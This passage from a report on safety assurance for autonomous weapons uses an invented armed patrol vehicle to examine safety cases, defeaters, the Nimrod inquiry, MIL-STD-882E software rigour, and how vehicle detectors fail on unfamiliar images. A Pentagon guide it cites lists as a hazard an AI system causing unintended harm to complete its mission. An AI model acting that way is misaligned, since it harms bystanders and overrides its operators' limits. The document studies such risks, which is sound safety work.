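| It fires only on hostile vehicles, and not when anyone else is in the line of fire | Error rates for each kind of vehicle and person in the domain, in all permitted weather and light; trials with decoys and camouflage; analysis of the decision logic |
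| It cannot fire unless a guard has armed it | Circuit diagrams showing a separate break in the firing circuit; proof or exhaustive tests of the arming logic; analysis of single faults that could defeat both |
| Neither the vehicle nor its rounds leave the zone | Tests of navigation with satellite signals jammed or faked; a survey of safe firing directions; tests of the gun's mechanical stops |
| It halts and disarms within two seconds of a stop command | Timed tests at full speed on the worst slope; tests of the radio link from every part of the zone |
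| Outside its operating domain, it notices in time and disarms | Trials at the edges of the domain, such as sleet and dense fog; tests with failed sensors |

The argument also needs evidence that these sub-claims cover all the serious hazards. If the vehicle could catch fire in its garage with a full load of ammunition, all five sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false. SACE covers only hazards that come from autonomy, and leaves fires and faulty fuzes to ordinary safety engineering.

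The second sub-claim is probably the easiest to support, because engineers have long experience of keeping guns and missiles from going off by accident. The first is the hardest, because it depends on learned software and on judging hostility, which a picture may not show, and because enemies will try to disguise themselves.

### How a defeater works

SACE sets out what the team should argue, but a set of templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) gives more help with challenging the argument. They work at the safety consultancy Adelard and wrote the templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK Ministry of Defence. The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, learned sensors, and changes to the system over time. To support the top claim, the team must show that the requirements capture safe behaviour, that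 the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. The material on later changes fills a gap in SACE, which covers only the work done before deployment.

Reviewers criticize the argument mainly by raising defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even though the claim may still be true. Reviewers write the defeaters into the diagram of the argument, next to the claims they concern. The team then has to answer each one with new evidence, a changed design or a narrower claim, or explain why it does not apply.

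One sub-claim is that the patrol vehicle halts and disarms within two seconds of a stop command. Suppose the vehicle has passed all 500 stop tests on a range. A recording of it taking five seconds to stop on wet grass would be a rebutting defeater. A reviewer might instead write "unless an enemy jams the radio". All 500 tests used a clear radio link, so they are not evidence about jamming, and a weapon's operating domain has to include enemy action. The sub-claim would then lack enough support, and so would the top claim, which needs all five sub-claims.

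The team could make the vehicle stop and disarm whenever it loses the link for more than a second, then repeat the tests with a jammer running. That might well restore the sub-claim. But anyone with a jammer could then switch off the base's defences, so its commander will want the vehicle to keep fighting when the link drops. If the vehicle is set to do that, the defeater applies again.

Bloomfield and colleagues avoided this conflict by designing the templates for a transport vehicle and a surveillance drone with only passive defences, such as armour, so that there would be "limited tension between operational needs and safety". They also left out the ethics and legality of autonomous weapons. The templates' logic applies to the patrol vehicle, but the vehicle's designers would have to work out the hardest part, the decision to fire, themselves.

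To collect defeaters, the consultants held two workshops in 2020 with staff from the ministry and Dstl and outside experts. Some of the answers in the resulting tables are concrete, such as adding a monitor or running more tests, but others are weak. For example, when a team cannot find established standards to follow, the suggestions include employing a broad range of experts and deploying the system "in limited capacity to gain confidence". For an armed robot, that could mean gaining confidence by putting the soldiers who work near it at risk. To their credit, the consultants also list not deploying the system as an option when nobody can show that the risk is tolerable. They acknowledge that an answer may only reduce a doubt, and that methods for calculating how much doubt remains are still being researched.

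### The objection that authors look for support

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Both sides of the debate still cite her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Her main worry is confirmation bias, because an engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for different evidence from one who has to find out how it could kill someone.

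The bias may also affect the people who are supposed to catch it. In a 2014 discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, a forum for safety engineers, one member summarised Leveson's view that a regulator who reads a persuasive argument may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of opposing it. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". In another discussion on the list, a contributor similarly wrote that some companies present the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors.

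These replies are fair, but they rely on personal experience. Civil aviation's rules also draw on decades of accident reports, so engineers know where to look for hazards even if they would prefer not to look. The designers of an autonomous weapon have few such reports, so a biased search for hazards is likely to do more damage.

### What went wrong with the Nimrod

The strongest evidence for the objection is the Nimrod accident that led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority. The Royal Air Force aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank, run back along the fuselage and reached a very hot air duct.

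The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before the fire, took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* lists its errors. The safety case said the compartment where the fire started had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. It said the hot duct was used only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had had about 30 such leaks a year as early as 1988. 40% of the hazards were still open when the contractor delivered its reports.

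Any mechanic or crew member could have corrected several of these errors, but hardly anybody at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. The full version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. The people who produced it assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew, which is very close to what Leveson warns about.

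Still, the Nimrod does not show that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. The same people, making the same assumption and lacking the same contact with the crews, might have missed the duct just as easily with a checklist. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he called them "invaluable tools", but said they had become "positively dangerous" when consultants produced thick, glossy documents that gave people a false sense of security.

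He recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, keep them short and involve the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases.

Haddon-Cave's warnings apply to York's methods too. SACE presents its arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes for claims branch down to the evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams like these that were yards long, and he warned that complexity gives "false comfort". The patrol vehicle's full diagram would have hundreds of boxes, and a reader could easily admire it without asking whether any tests with a jammer support the claim about the radio link.

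### Whether the remedies work

Defenders of safety cases accept some of this criticism. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, York researchers who also helped write SACE, called the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They rejected others, such as the idea that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development. They also pointed out that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost.

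Defeaters are the most direct remedy, because they make looking for flaws part of the job. But the people who write them can be biased too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, unexpected operating conditions and invalid evidence. For example, one drone's safety case relied on the battery having enough charge for the flight, and the defeater was "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". Reviewers could use the categories as a checklist.

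The researchers searched 20 years of literature but ended up with only six safety arguments, from ten papers, because few safety cases are public. They also warn that a search for defeaters can become superficial without a systematic process. A team could fill its diagram with easy defeaters and answer them all, but leave out the one about jamming.

A year later, the same group proposed a remedy in *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers record defeaters inconsistently, often without noting who raised them or why they were dismissed. The proposed card has spaces for this information, the remaining risk, and events that should reopen the question. An auditor could see from it that someone had raised jamming as a concern and that a manager had overruled them. The group tried the cards on two case studies, which shows that engineers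 can fill them in, but it has not yet done user studies or shown that the cards help reviewers find more flaws.

A fairly simple experiment could test that. Researchers could plant known errors in a safety case, give it to two groups of reviewers, ask only one group to search for defeaters, and count the errors each group finds. Until someone does this on a large enough scale, the argument for defeaters rests mostly on common sense. It is still a decent argument, since defeaters cost little compared with a weapon programme and a single good one can prevent a death.

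Independent review is an older remedy, but it did not save the Nimrod aircraft. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the safety case, according to the extract from Haddon-Cave's review published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check whether a team had followed the process, not whether its argument was true. A better reviewer for the patrol vehicle would inspect it with a mechanic and the circuit diagram to check that the break in the firing circuit is really there. SACE recommends that design reviewers for high-risk systems come from a different organisation, but this helps only if they also have the skill and time to disagree.

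Monitoring in service could have saved the Nimrod, because the evidence against its safety case already existed. Maintenance crews had recorded the leaks, and earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and get back into the fuselage. Nobody compared those records with the safety case's claims. For the patrol vehicle, the team could list every assumption the argument depends on, such as "the gate is closed at night", and have someone check each one against the base's logs every month. If the logs show that drivers prop the gate open three nights a week, the claim that the vehicle stays in the zone needs new evidence before the next patrol.

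## How much proof the software must supply

Most of the programs on a patrol vehicle could crash without hurting anybody. The one that records fuel use needs much less checking than the one that fires the gun. American weapons projects follow Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), to decide how much checking each program needs. The method works well for code written by people but badly for learned recognition software, which is the part of an autonomous weapon that most needs checking.

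### From severity to a list of tasks

For a mechanical part, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. They can use the records of thousands of brake hoses to estimate how often one bursts. Programmers usually write software for one system, so no such records exist. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has.

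Severity has four grades. Harm is catastrophic if it could include a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The lower grades are critical, such as a permanent partial disability; marginal, such as an injury that makes someone miss a day of work; and negligible. Because one death is graded the same as fifty, software that can fire a gun is almost always in the top grade.

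The software control category grades how much could still prevent an accident after the software goes wrong. Severity and control category together give the software criticality index, on which 1 demands the most work. For catastrophic harm, the matrix reads:

| Software control category | What the software does | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no assured way for anyone or anything to step in | 1 |
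| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent protections against each hazardous condition | 2 |
| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety information, but they need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 |
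| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 |

"Autonomous" has a different meaning here than in Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous because a person picks its target. Its steering software could still be in category 1 if nothing can stop the missile once it goes astray.

The index then sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum set of analyses and tests:

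| Index | Required tasks | Risk rating if tasks are missing | Who may accept that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious | A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium | The programme manager |
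| 4 | Test safety | Low | The programme manager |
| 5 | None | None | Nobody needs to |

Engineers must put these entries into contracts, but the entries are very short. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) expands them into a long checklist. For example, programmers must test individual units of code at every level from 4 to 1, but only level 1 requires detailed walkthroughs, in which programmers go through the safety-critical code together. The buyer and the developer may agree to drop tasks from a level if they record their reasons.

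### What happens when tasks are missing

A programme can continue even if a task is missing. If the team leaves out any index 1 task, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High and take the matter to the programme manager. The manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal risk assessment for the top acquisition official to sign. A users' representative of equal rank to that official must also agree.

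Someone with the right authority must accept the risk before anyone faces it, so a prototype may need one acceptance for a firing trial and another for fielding. If accident reports later show that the risk is higher than the team thought, the responsible official must decide again whether to accept it.

Even after completing every task, the team must use the results to judge how likely an accident is and rate the risk on the ordinary scale. A catastrophic accident that is "improbable", which generally means a chance of less than one in a million, still rates as Medium. A lethal hazard can get a better rating only if the designers eliminate it, and warnings or training never count as elimination.

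### Scoring the patrol vehicle twice

In the first design, the patrol vehicle's recognition software picks out a hostile truck and sends the firing command straight to the gun. A guard armed the weapon earlier but has no time to stop the shot. A mistake could kill somebody, so the severity is catastrophic. The software is in category 1 and gets index 1.

In the second design, an independent interlock of two separate devices holds the firing circuit open. Each device runs a short, hand-written program, and both must close the circuit before the gun can fire. Each checks that the guard has armed the weapon, that the gun points in a safe direction, and that no friendly vehicle's radio tag answers from the line of fire. If reviewers accept that these checks cover every hazardous condition, the recognition software moves to category 3.

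| | Acting alone | With the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Control category | 1 | 3 |
| Criticality index | 1 | 2 |
| Analysis of the recognition code | Required | Not required |
| Rating if tasks are missing | High | Serious |
| Who may accept that risk | The top acquisition official | A program executive officer |

The condition about covering every hazard is hard to meet. A civilian ambulance that strays into the zone has no radio tag, so the interlock would let the vehicle fire on it. For that hazard, the recognition software still acts alone and belongs in category 1. An interlock with only one device might move the software only to category 2, which has the same index as category 1 when the harm is catastrophic.

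A guard who approved each shot could keep the vehicle from firing on the ambulance, given enough time and a separate view of the target. But the guard would then be selecting the targets, so the vehicle would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

The interlock's own programs need checking too, because people's lives now depend on them. The trade is still worthwhile, since engineers can thoroughly analyse a few hundred lines of hand-written code. However, the scoring gives managers an incentive to argue for category 3, because winning that rating saves the cost of the code analysis and sends any missing tasks to a less senior official. Reviewers such as the Navy's weapons safety board should therefore scrutinise any claim that an interlock covers everything.

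### What code coverage measures

At the top level of rigour, the joint checklist calls for a strict form of code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Suppose programmers write the patrol vehicle's firing rule by hand. The vehicle may fire if the weapon is armed, the target is hostile and the target is inside the zone. Five possible tests are:

| Test | Armed | Hostile | In the zone | Correct result |
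|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fire |
| B | No | No | No | Hold fire |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Hold fire |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | Hold fire |
| E | Yes | Yes | No | Hold fire |

Statement coverage, the weakest measure, is met when the tests have run every line. The checklist requires it from level 3 upwards. Condition/decision coverage, which starts at level 2, is met when each condition, and the rule as a whole, has been both true and false during testing. Tests A and B are enough to meet it.

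But if a programmer typed "or" where the rule needs "and", the vehicle would fire when any one of the conditions held, and it would still pass tests A and B. Level 1 therefore adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Tests A, C, D and E do this, and the faulty program fails C, D and E by firing when it should not.

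MC/DC works because a programmer put the rule into the code, where a tester can find each condition. A recognition network has no line of code that defines an ambulance. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, using millions of numbers called weights, which are set by training. A single photograph can make the program run nearly every line. Replacing the trained weights with random ones would hardly change the coverage score, but the vehicle would then label trucks and ambulances at random.

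Other level 1 tasks have the same problem, such as verifying that every variable in the safety-critical code has a predefined behaviour that serves its purpose. Nobody defined in advance what any particular weight in the network should do, and the developers probably could not work it out afterwards.

Testers also cannot try every possible input. A picture made of 64 squares, each black or white, is too coarse to show a recognisable truck, yet it has about 18 billion billion versions. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years.

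Checking the code around the network is still useful, because a fault there could feed the network an old image or attach its answer to the wrong target. Ordinary code analysis is good at finding such faults, but this analysis provides very little evidence that the network can recognise an ambulance.

### The Navy paper of 2021

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which runs the Navy's weapons safety board, paid for an early study of this problem. The study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), tries out the standard on an invented system. Two robots each carry a hazardous package to the same person and must arrive at the same moment. They navigate by satellite until they are close, and then an image recognition network takes over. Delivery to the wrong person counts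 as a catastrophic accident. The scenario closely resembles two missiles converging on one target, and the paper calls the network a "seeker", the usual word for a missile's homing device.

The researchers found no gaps in how the standard identifies dangerous functions, because it scores them by severity and control category, which do not depend on how developers made the software. But for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe, they judged that it would "likely be impossible" to carry out the full set of tasks at index 1. They also warned that no guidance existed on analysing the safety of such functions, and that this would prevent their certification.

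Its main advice was to reduce the network's control, ideally to category 3, by adding a person or conventional technology as a check. It also advised safety engineers to ask whether a function needs machine learning and, if it does, to find out where the training data came from, how well the data match real operations, and whether outsiders will review the data.

This was a reasoned judgment about a system the team was still building, so it does not prove that the tasks are impossible. The reasoning is convincing for code analysis, but the advice solves less than it seems to, because Index 2 still requires a design analysis and the joint checklist still asks for condition/decision coverage at that level. The researchers listed as an open question what it would mean to analyse a network's architecture, design or code when its developer has a limited understanding of how it works. An interlock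 makes the vehicle safer mainly because it can physically prevent a shot, whatever happens to the score.

A table in the same paper lists the people involved and what each knows. Safety engineers know that the AI affects safety and that they have no suitable tasks for checking it. The programme manager is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the risk. The soldier or sailor who uses the weapon assumes it is safe.

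### What has changed since

Three months after the Navy paper, the Pentagon updated its 2007 safety advice for robots and drones. The new *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains 36 precepts, or general rules, for managing, operating and designing uncrewed systems. It lists hazards that older guidance hardly considered, such as an AI system that causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. Programmes should record and explain any departure from the precepts, and have it approved by the official who accepts the resulting risk.

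The precepts supplement the standard without changing its software tables, and they do not prescribe test or verification methods. They can help a team notice a hazard early, but they do not specify what evidence would replace code analysis for a learned function.

The standard has changed slowly. In February 2021 the Pentagon decided to set up a working group on it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that specialists had found 62 gaps. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or replacing parts of it with civil standards. If the Pentagon kept the standard, the Air Force would prepare version 882F, and 882G might follow.

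One amendment, issued in September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. A team building an autonomous weapon can therefore no longer easily treat a struck ambulance as purely a matter for commanders and lawyers, but the amendment does not help the team show that its recognition software works. As of early December 2026, 882F does not appear to be out, and rules that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued for a test centre on 1 May still refer to 882E.

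The Army's safety office for aviation and missiles considers current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI, according to Mutuel in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*. The office has begun to revise its software regulation at every step, from the severity scale and control categories to the required tasks. It expects to receive AI systems whose decisions a person can override, but it does not list systems that no one can override, which leaves out the hardest case, a weapon like the patrol vehicle when it acts alone.

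Mutuel also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, a method that Leveson helped develop. Engineers ask how each command in a system could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long, or should not have been given. This can reveal accidents in which no part fails, such as when a weapon correctly fires at a truck but also hits the sentry behind it. Mutuel calls such methods a possible approach but "not a complete solution". They identify what the recognition software must never do, but the team still has to show that the software will not do it.

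The problem was still open a year or so later at the Army's Armaments Center, which develops guns and ammunition. Werner (2025) wrote that AI creates a need there for new testing and verification methods, among other things, and described the Army's approval for issuing equipment to soldiers as the "critical path" for deployment. Any delay in finding suitable evidence is therefore likely to delay the weapon's deployment.

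### Whether the tasks are the wrong yardstick

Developers can fairly object that the network is failing a test meant for something else. An army trains, tests and supervises a sentry without inspecting his brain cells. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) make a similar comparison in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, the slides for the Navy paper. They say that people and AI systems both need the right training, and that the most anyone can expect from either is success most of the time.

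The objection is right about code coverage, because a measure that gives trained and random weights the same score cannot be a good test of recognition. The Pentagon seems to agree, at least in part. In *Workforce Development*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) presented course plans that include a separate criticality index for machine learning and separate level-of-rigour tasks for AI. The Navy paper suggests what such tasks might involve, such as checking whether corrupted messages from another part of the system would call for more varied training data, and whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will work.

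The comparison with a sentry is weaker. Armies have thousands of years of experience of how sentries fail. They know that a sentry who recognises an ambulance in daylight will probably recognise it with mud on the doors, but they cannot assume this about a neural network. A sentry can also say that something looks odd and ask for help, whereas a network may label an object with high confidence even when it is unlike anything in the training data.

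Engineers read safety-critical code because tests cover only a few of the situations a program will meet, and the code shows what it will do in the others. Dropping this analysis for a learned function leaves its behavior in untested situations unknown. Careful records of the training data are useful, but a team could keep perfect records and still produce a network that confuses ambulances with trucks in fog.

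Justifying new tasks would therefore require evidence that networks which pass them make fewer dangerous mistakes in conditions the developers did not test. The older tasks have at least some evidence of this kind for hand-written code, from the long safety record of airliner software. The public material on the AI tasks lists them but includes no comparable evidence.

Until that evidence exists, it is reasonable to keep rating a learned firing function as High risk when nobody can complete the top-level tasks. The rating may overstate the risk of a particular network, which could be more accurate than any sentry. But it means the service's top acquisition official makes the decision. That official can ask what the developers know about the network's mistakes, and will have signed the decision if the vehicle later shoots an ambulance.

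## Why learned perception fails outside the conditions it was tested in

A trained network's code reveals so little that the safety case for a learned component has to rest on other evidence. The case for the patrol vehicle's recognition software, or detector, must show that dangerous mistakes are rare enough throughout the operating domain. Test results can show this only if the test images resemble those the cameras will capture in use, and in a war they often won't.

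The York method for collecting this evidence is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets it out in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for a driverless car's stop-sign detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full process to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that it yields 34 pieces of evidence.

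### Requirements for the detector

AMLAS first assigns the detector its share of the whole system's safety requirements. A second stage turns that share into numbers that developers can test. In the car example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres, falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These figures depend on the rest of the car. At 25 frames a second, a 1% rate of false signs would mean one every four seconds on average, so the car has to combine many frames before it brakes.

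The patrol vehicle needs a separate limit for each kind of mistake, because labelling an ambulance as an enemy truck is far worse than labelling a tractor as an ambulance. Paterson and colleagues combine their three requirements into one minimum score, which would be a poor choice for a weapon because finding more trucks could offset shooting more ambulances in the score. The 2021 guidance warns against relying on a single measure and points out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.

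The detector must also stay within its limits in all the listed conditions. The stop-sign example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. The patrol vehicle's list would also need smoke, dust and camouflage. The evidence from these two stages is a table of maximum error rates and a review, by people who know the base, of why those rates are low enough.

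### Data, training and verification

The third stage is to check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the patrol vehicle, relevant images come from the type of camera the vehicle uses, mounted at the same height. Complete data cover the listed conditions, and balanced data contain enough examples of each kind of object. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels. In an eye-scan study that the guidance cites, a model's errors fell by 30% after three specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

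Real data nearly always have gaps, and the developers have to explain why those gaps are acceptable. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that British roads don't use. They also have too few pictures of heavy rain and add artificial ones. The patrol vehicle's team could film the base's ambulances at the gate every day for a year, but might have only a few photographs of the enemy's newest truck. At this stage, the developers produce a log of each image's source, a count of images for each condition, and a justification of the gaps.

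The team divides the images into three sets. Developers train the network on one and use another to choose between versions. A separate team keeps the third set, the verification data, secret from the developers, who could otherwise fix the network's mistakes on those images without fixing the general weakness.

Training, the fourth stage, produces a log of the developers' choices and the results of their own tests. The log can show that the developers were careful, but not that the detector is good. When ordinary code fails a test, a programmer can usually find the faulty line. With a neural network, developers often have to change the data or settings, retrain it and check whether the problem is gone.

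In the fifth stage, the separate team looks for realistic conditions that make the detector fail, such as fog combined with poor light and a partly hidden vehicle. If it lacks real images of these conditions, it can alter existing ones. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), for example, describes a test in which researchers covered parts of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle.

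Mathematical proof can help too, but its results are usually narrower. A proof may show that a network's answer for one photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, this is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest gradually adding simulated fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement. The team must then show that fog at the base will not get that thick. This stage yields error rates for each condition and, ideally, the points at which the detector stops being good enough.

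### Deployment

A detector that passed its tests on the developers' computers may perform worse on the vehicle, where a smaller computer may need a compressed version of the network. The team therefore repeats the tests on the vehicle's hardware. It also lists the assumptions behind the evidence and adds monitors to check them, such as a light sensor that disarms the weapon when the light is too low. The team then predicts the detector's likely errors and shows that the rest of the vehicle can tolerate them.

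The 2021 guidance suggests tolerating errors in a pedestrian detector that is right 80% of the time by taking a majority vote over several frames. A vote over five frames would be right about 94% of the time if errors in different frames were independent, but they rarely are. Fog that hides the red cross on an ambulance in one frame will probably hide it in the next four, in which case the vote will also be wrong.

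### Components that choose actions

AMLAS was written mainly for software that labels things. A learned component that chooses the patrol vehicle's route is harder to judge, because the safety of a single turn depends on where it leads. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for software that learns by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

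Developers usually train such software in a simulator rather than on a fixed set of images. They therefore write plans for training and testing, and have to justify the simulator itself. If wet slopes are less slippery in the simulator than in reality, the vehicle may learn to take them too fast.

In an Air Force experiment, AI planning software wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all the plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The general who described the experiment expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

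### What happens to detectors on new images

Even complete AMLAS evidence describes the detector's performance only on the team's images. Researchers have measured how much a detector's performance can change on other images. They usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it reports things that aren't there. A detection counts only if the box the software draws overlaps the true one closely enough, so the score is not the percentage of vehicles found.

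Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, ran one of the clearest tests in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026). They trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three collections of drone footage, most of it shot from 80 to 120 metres up. They tested it on other images from those collections and on two new collections, then trained it again with real infrared images from the new settings added.

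| Test images | Score without training on the new setting | Score with real infrared images from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar collections | 63.3 | 63.8 |
| New collection, similar view | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| New collection, filmed from 5 to 20 metres | 25.6 | 52.3 |

The low-altitude images seem to be harder anyway, because even the detector with the right training scored only 52.3 on them. The fairer comparison is therefore between 25.6 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity reduced the detector's score by about half. The top row is more worrying for a safety case, because the extra training made almost no difference on familiar images. A reviewer who saw only those results could not have known which detector would work better on the low flights.

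Eker and colleagues turned ordinary colour photographs from the new settings into imitation infrared images. The best method raised the low-altitude score to 40.6, but another sometimes moved the vehicles within the picture, so the labels no longer matched and the score fell to 21.1. A colour photograph also doesn't show whether a truck's engine is warm, which can change how the truck looks in infrared.

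*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) examines whether detectors trained on civilian images work on military ones. Researchers from TNO and several European defence companies tested eight families of detector on 3,316 frames of new footage from France and Norway, showing tanks, armoured carriers, cars and people, with some rain, snow and tree cover. The best overall score was 29.3, on a measure that accepts a fairly loose box around the object. On a stricter measure, no detector scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air.

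Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial views from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground views from 26.9 to 18.9. A team that improves the patrol vehicle's detector for one condition therefore has to retest it in the others.

These results don't show how well a specialised military detector would do. Some scores were low only because the labellers included a tank's gun barrel in the box and the software didn't. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effects of viewpoint and place are hard to separate. But the test was easier than the patrol vehicle's job in one important way, because it treated all vehicles as one class. A detector got full credit for finding a bus even if it couldn't distinguish the bus from a tank.

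A detector's accuracy can fall almost to zero when the type of image changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports on a detector that scored between 0.29 and 0.61 on three common image collections, but only 0.001 on infrared images of ships taken from space. The score measures how much the detector's output overlaps the true targets, and 1 is a perfect match.

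### Weather, damage and rare objects

Darkness or a damaged camera can have a similar effect even when the location stays the same. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested software that predicts from camera images whether a system will stay safe. The score is the chance that the software rates a random dangerous situation as riskier than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The software scored 0.944 in familiar conditions, 0.774 with blurred images and 0.676 in the dark.

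Average accuracy can hide a detector's errors on rare objects. If one test image in 200 shows an ambulance, a detector that gets every ambulance wrong can still be right 99.5% of the time. Teams therefore need separate results for each object that must not be shot, including unusual versions, such as an ambulance from an allied country. It is difficult to collect enough images of each and to run enough trials to show that a mistake is very rare.

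### When confidence scores are wrong

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each label. Designers could let the patrol vehicle fire only when the score is very high. This safeguard works if the detector is calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection research, explains that detectors often become poorly calibrated in new conditions. Standard methods for recalibrating them need labelled examples from the new setting, which an army may not have until it has been fighting there for some time.

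In the best-known official account, from 2021, an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles did well under perfect conditions, on images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. Testers then gave it images from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence implied 90%, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If the patrol vehicle's detector behaved the same way, a rule allowing the vehicle to fire only at 90% confidence would let through three wrong targets for every right one.

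Simpson didn't think the Air Force should give up on such programs. The two TNO studies show that the underlying problem remained five years later. Some companies have responded by limiting what the software may do. Military Times reported that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

Researchers have improved calibration since 2021, but better calibration does not improve detection itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study of street scenes with added fog in which recalibration made the confidence scores match the detector's actual accuracy more closely, but the detector still located objects less accurately. In another study, a detector moved to unfamiliar road images erred mainly by missing objects. Both studies set their confidence thresholds on familiar data, so neither could guarantee how many objects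 the detector would miss in new conditions. The patrol vehicle could, for example, miss the sentry standing behind an enemy truck.

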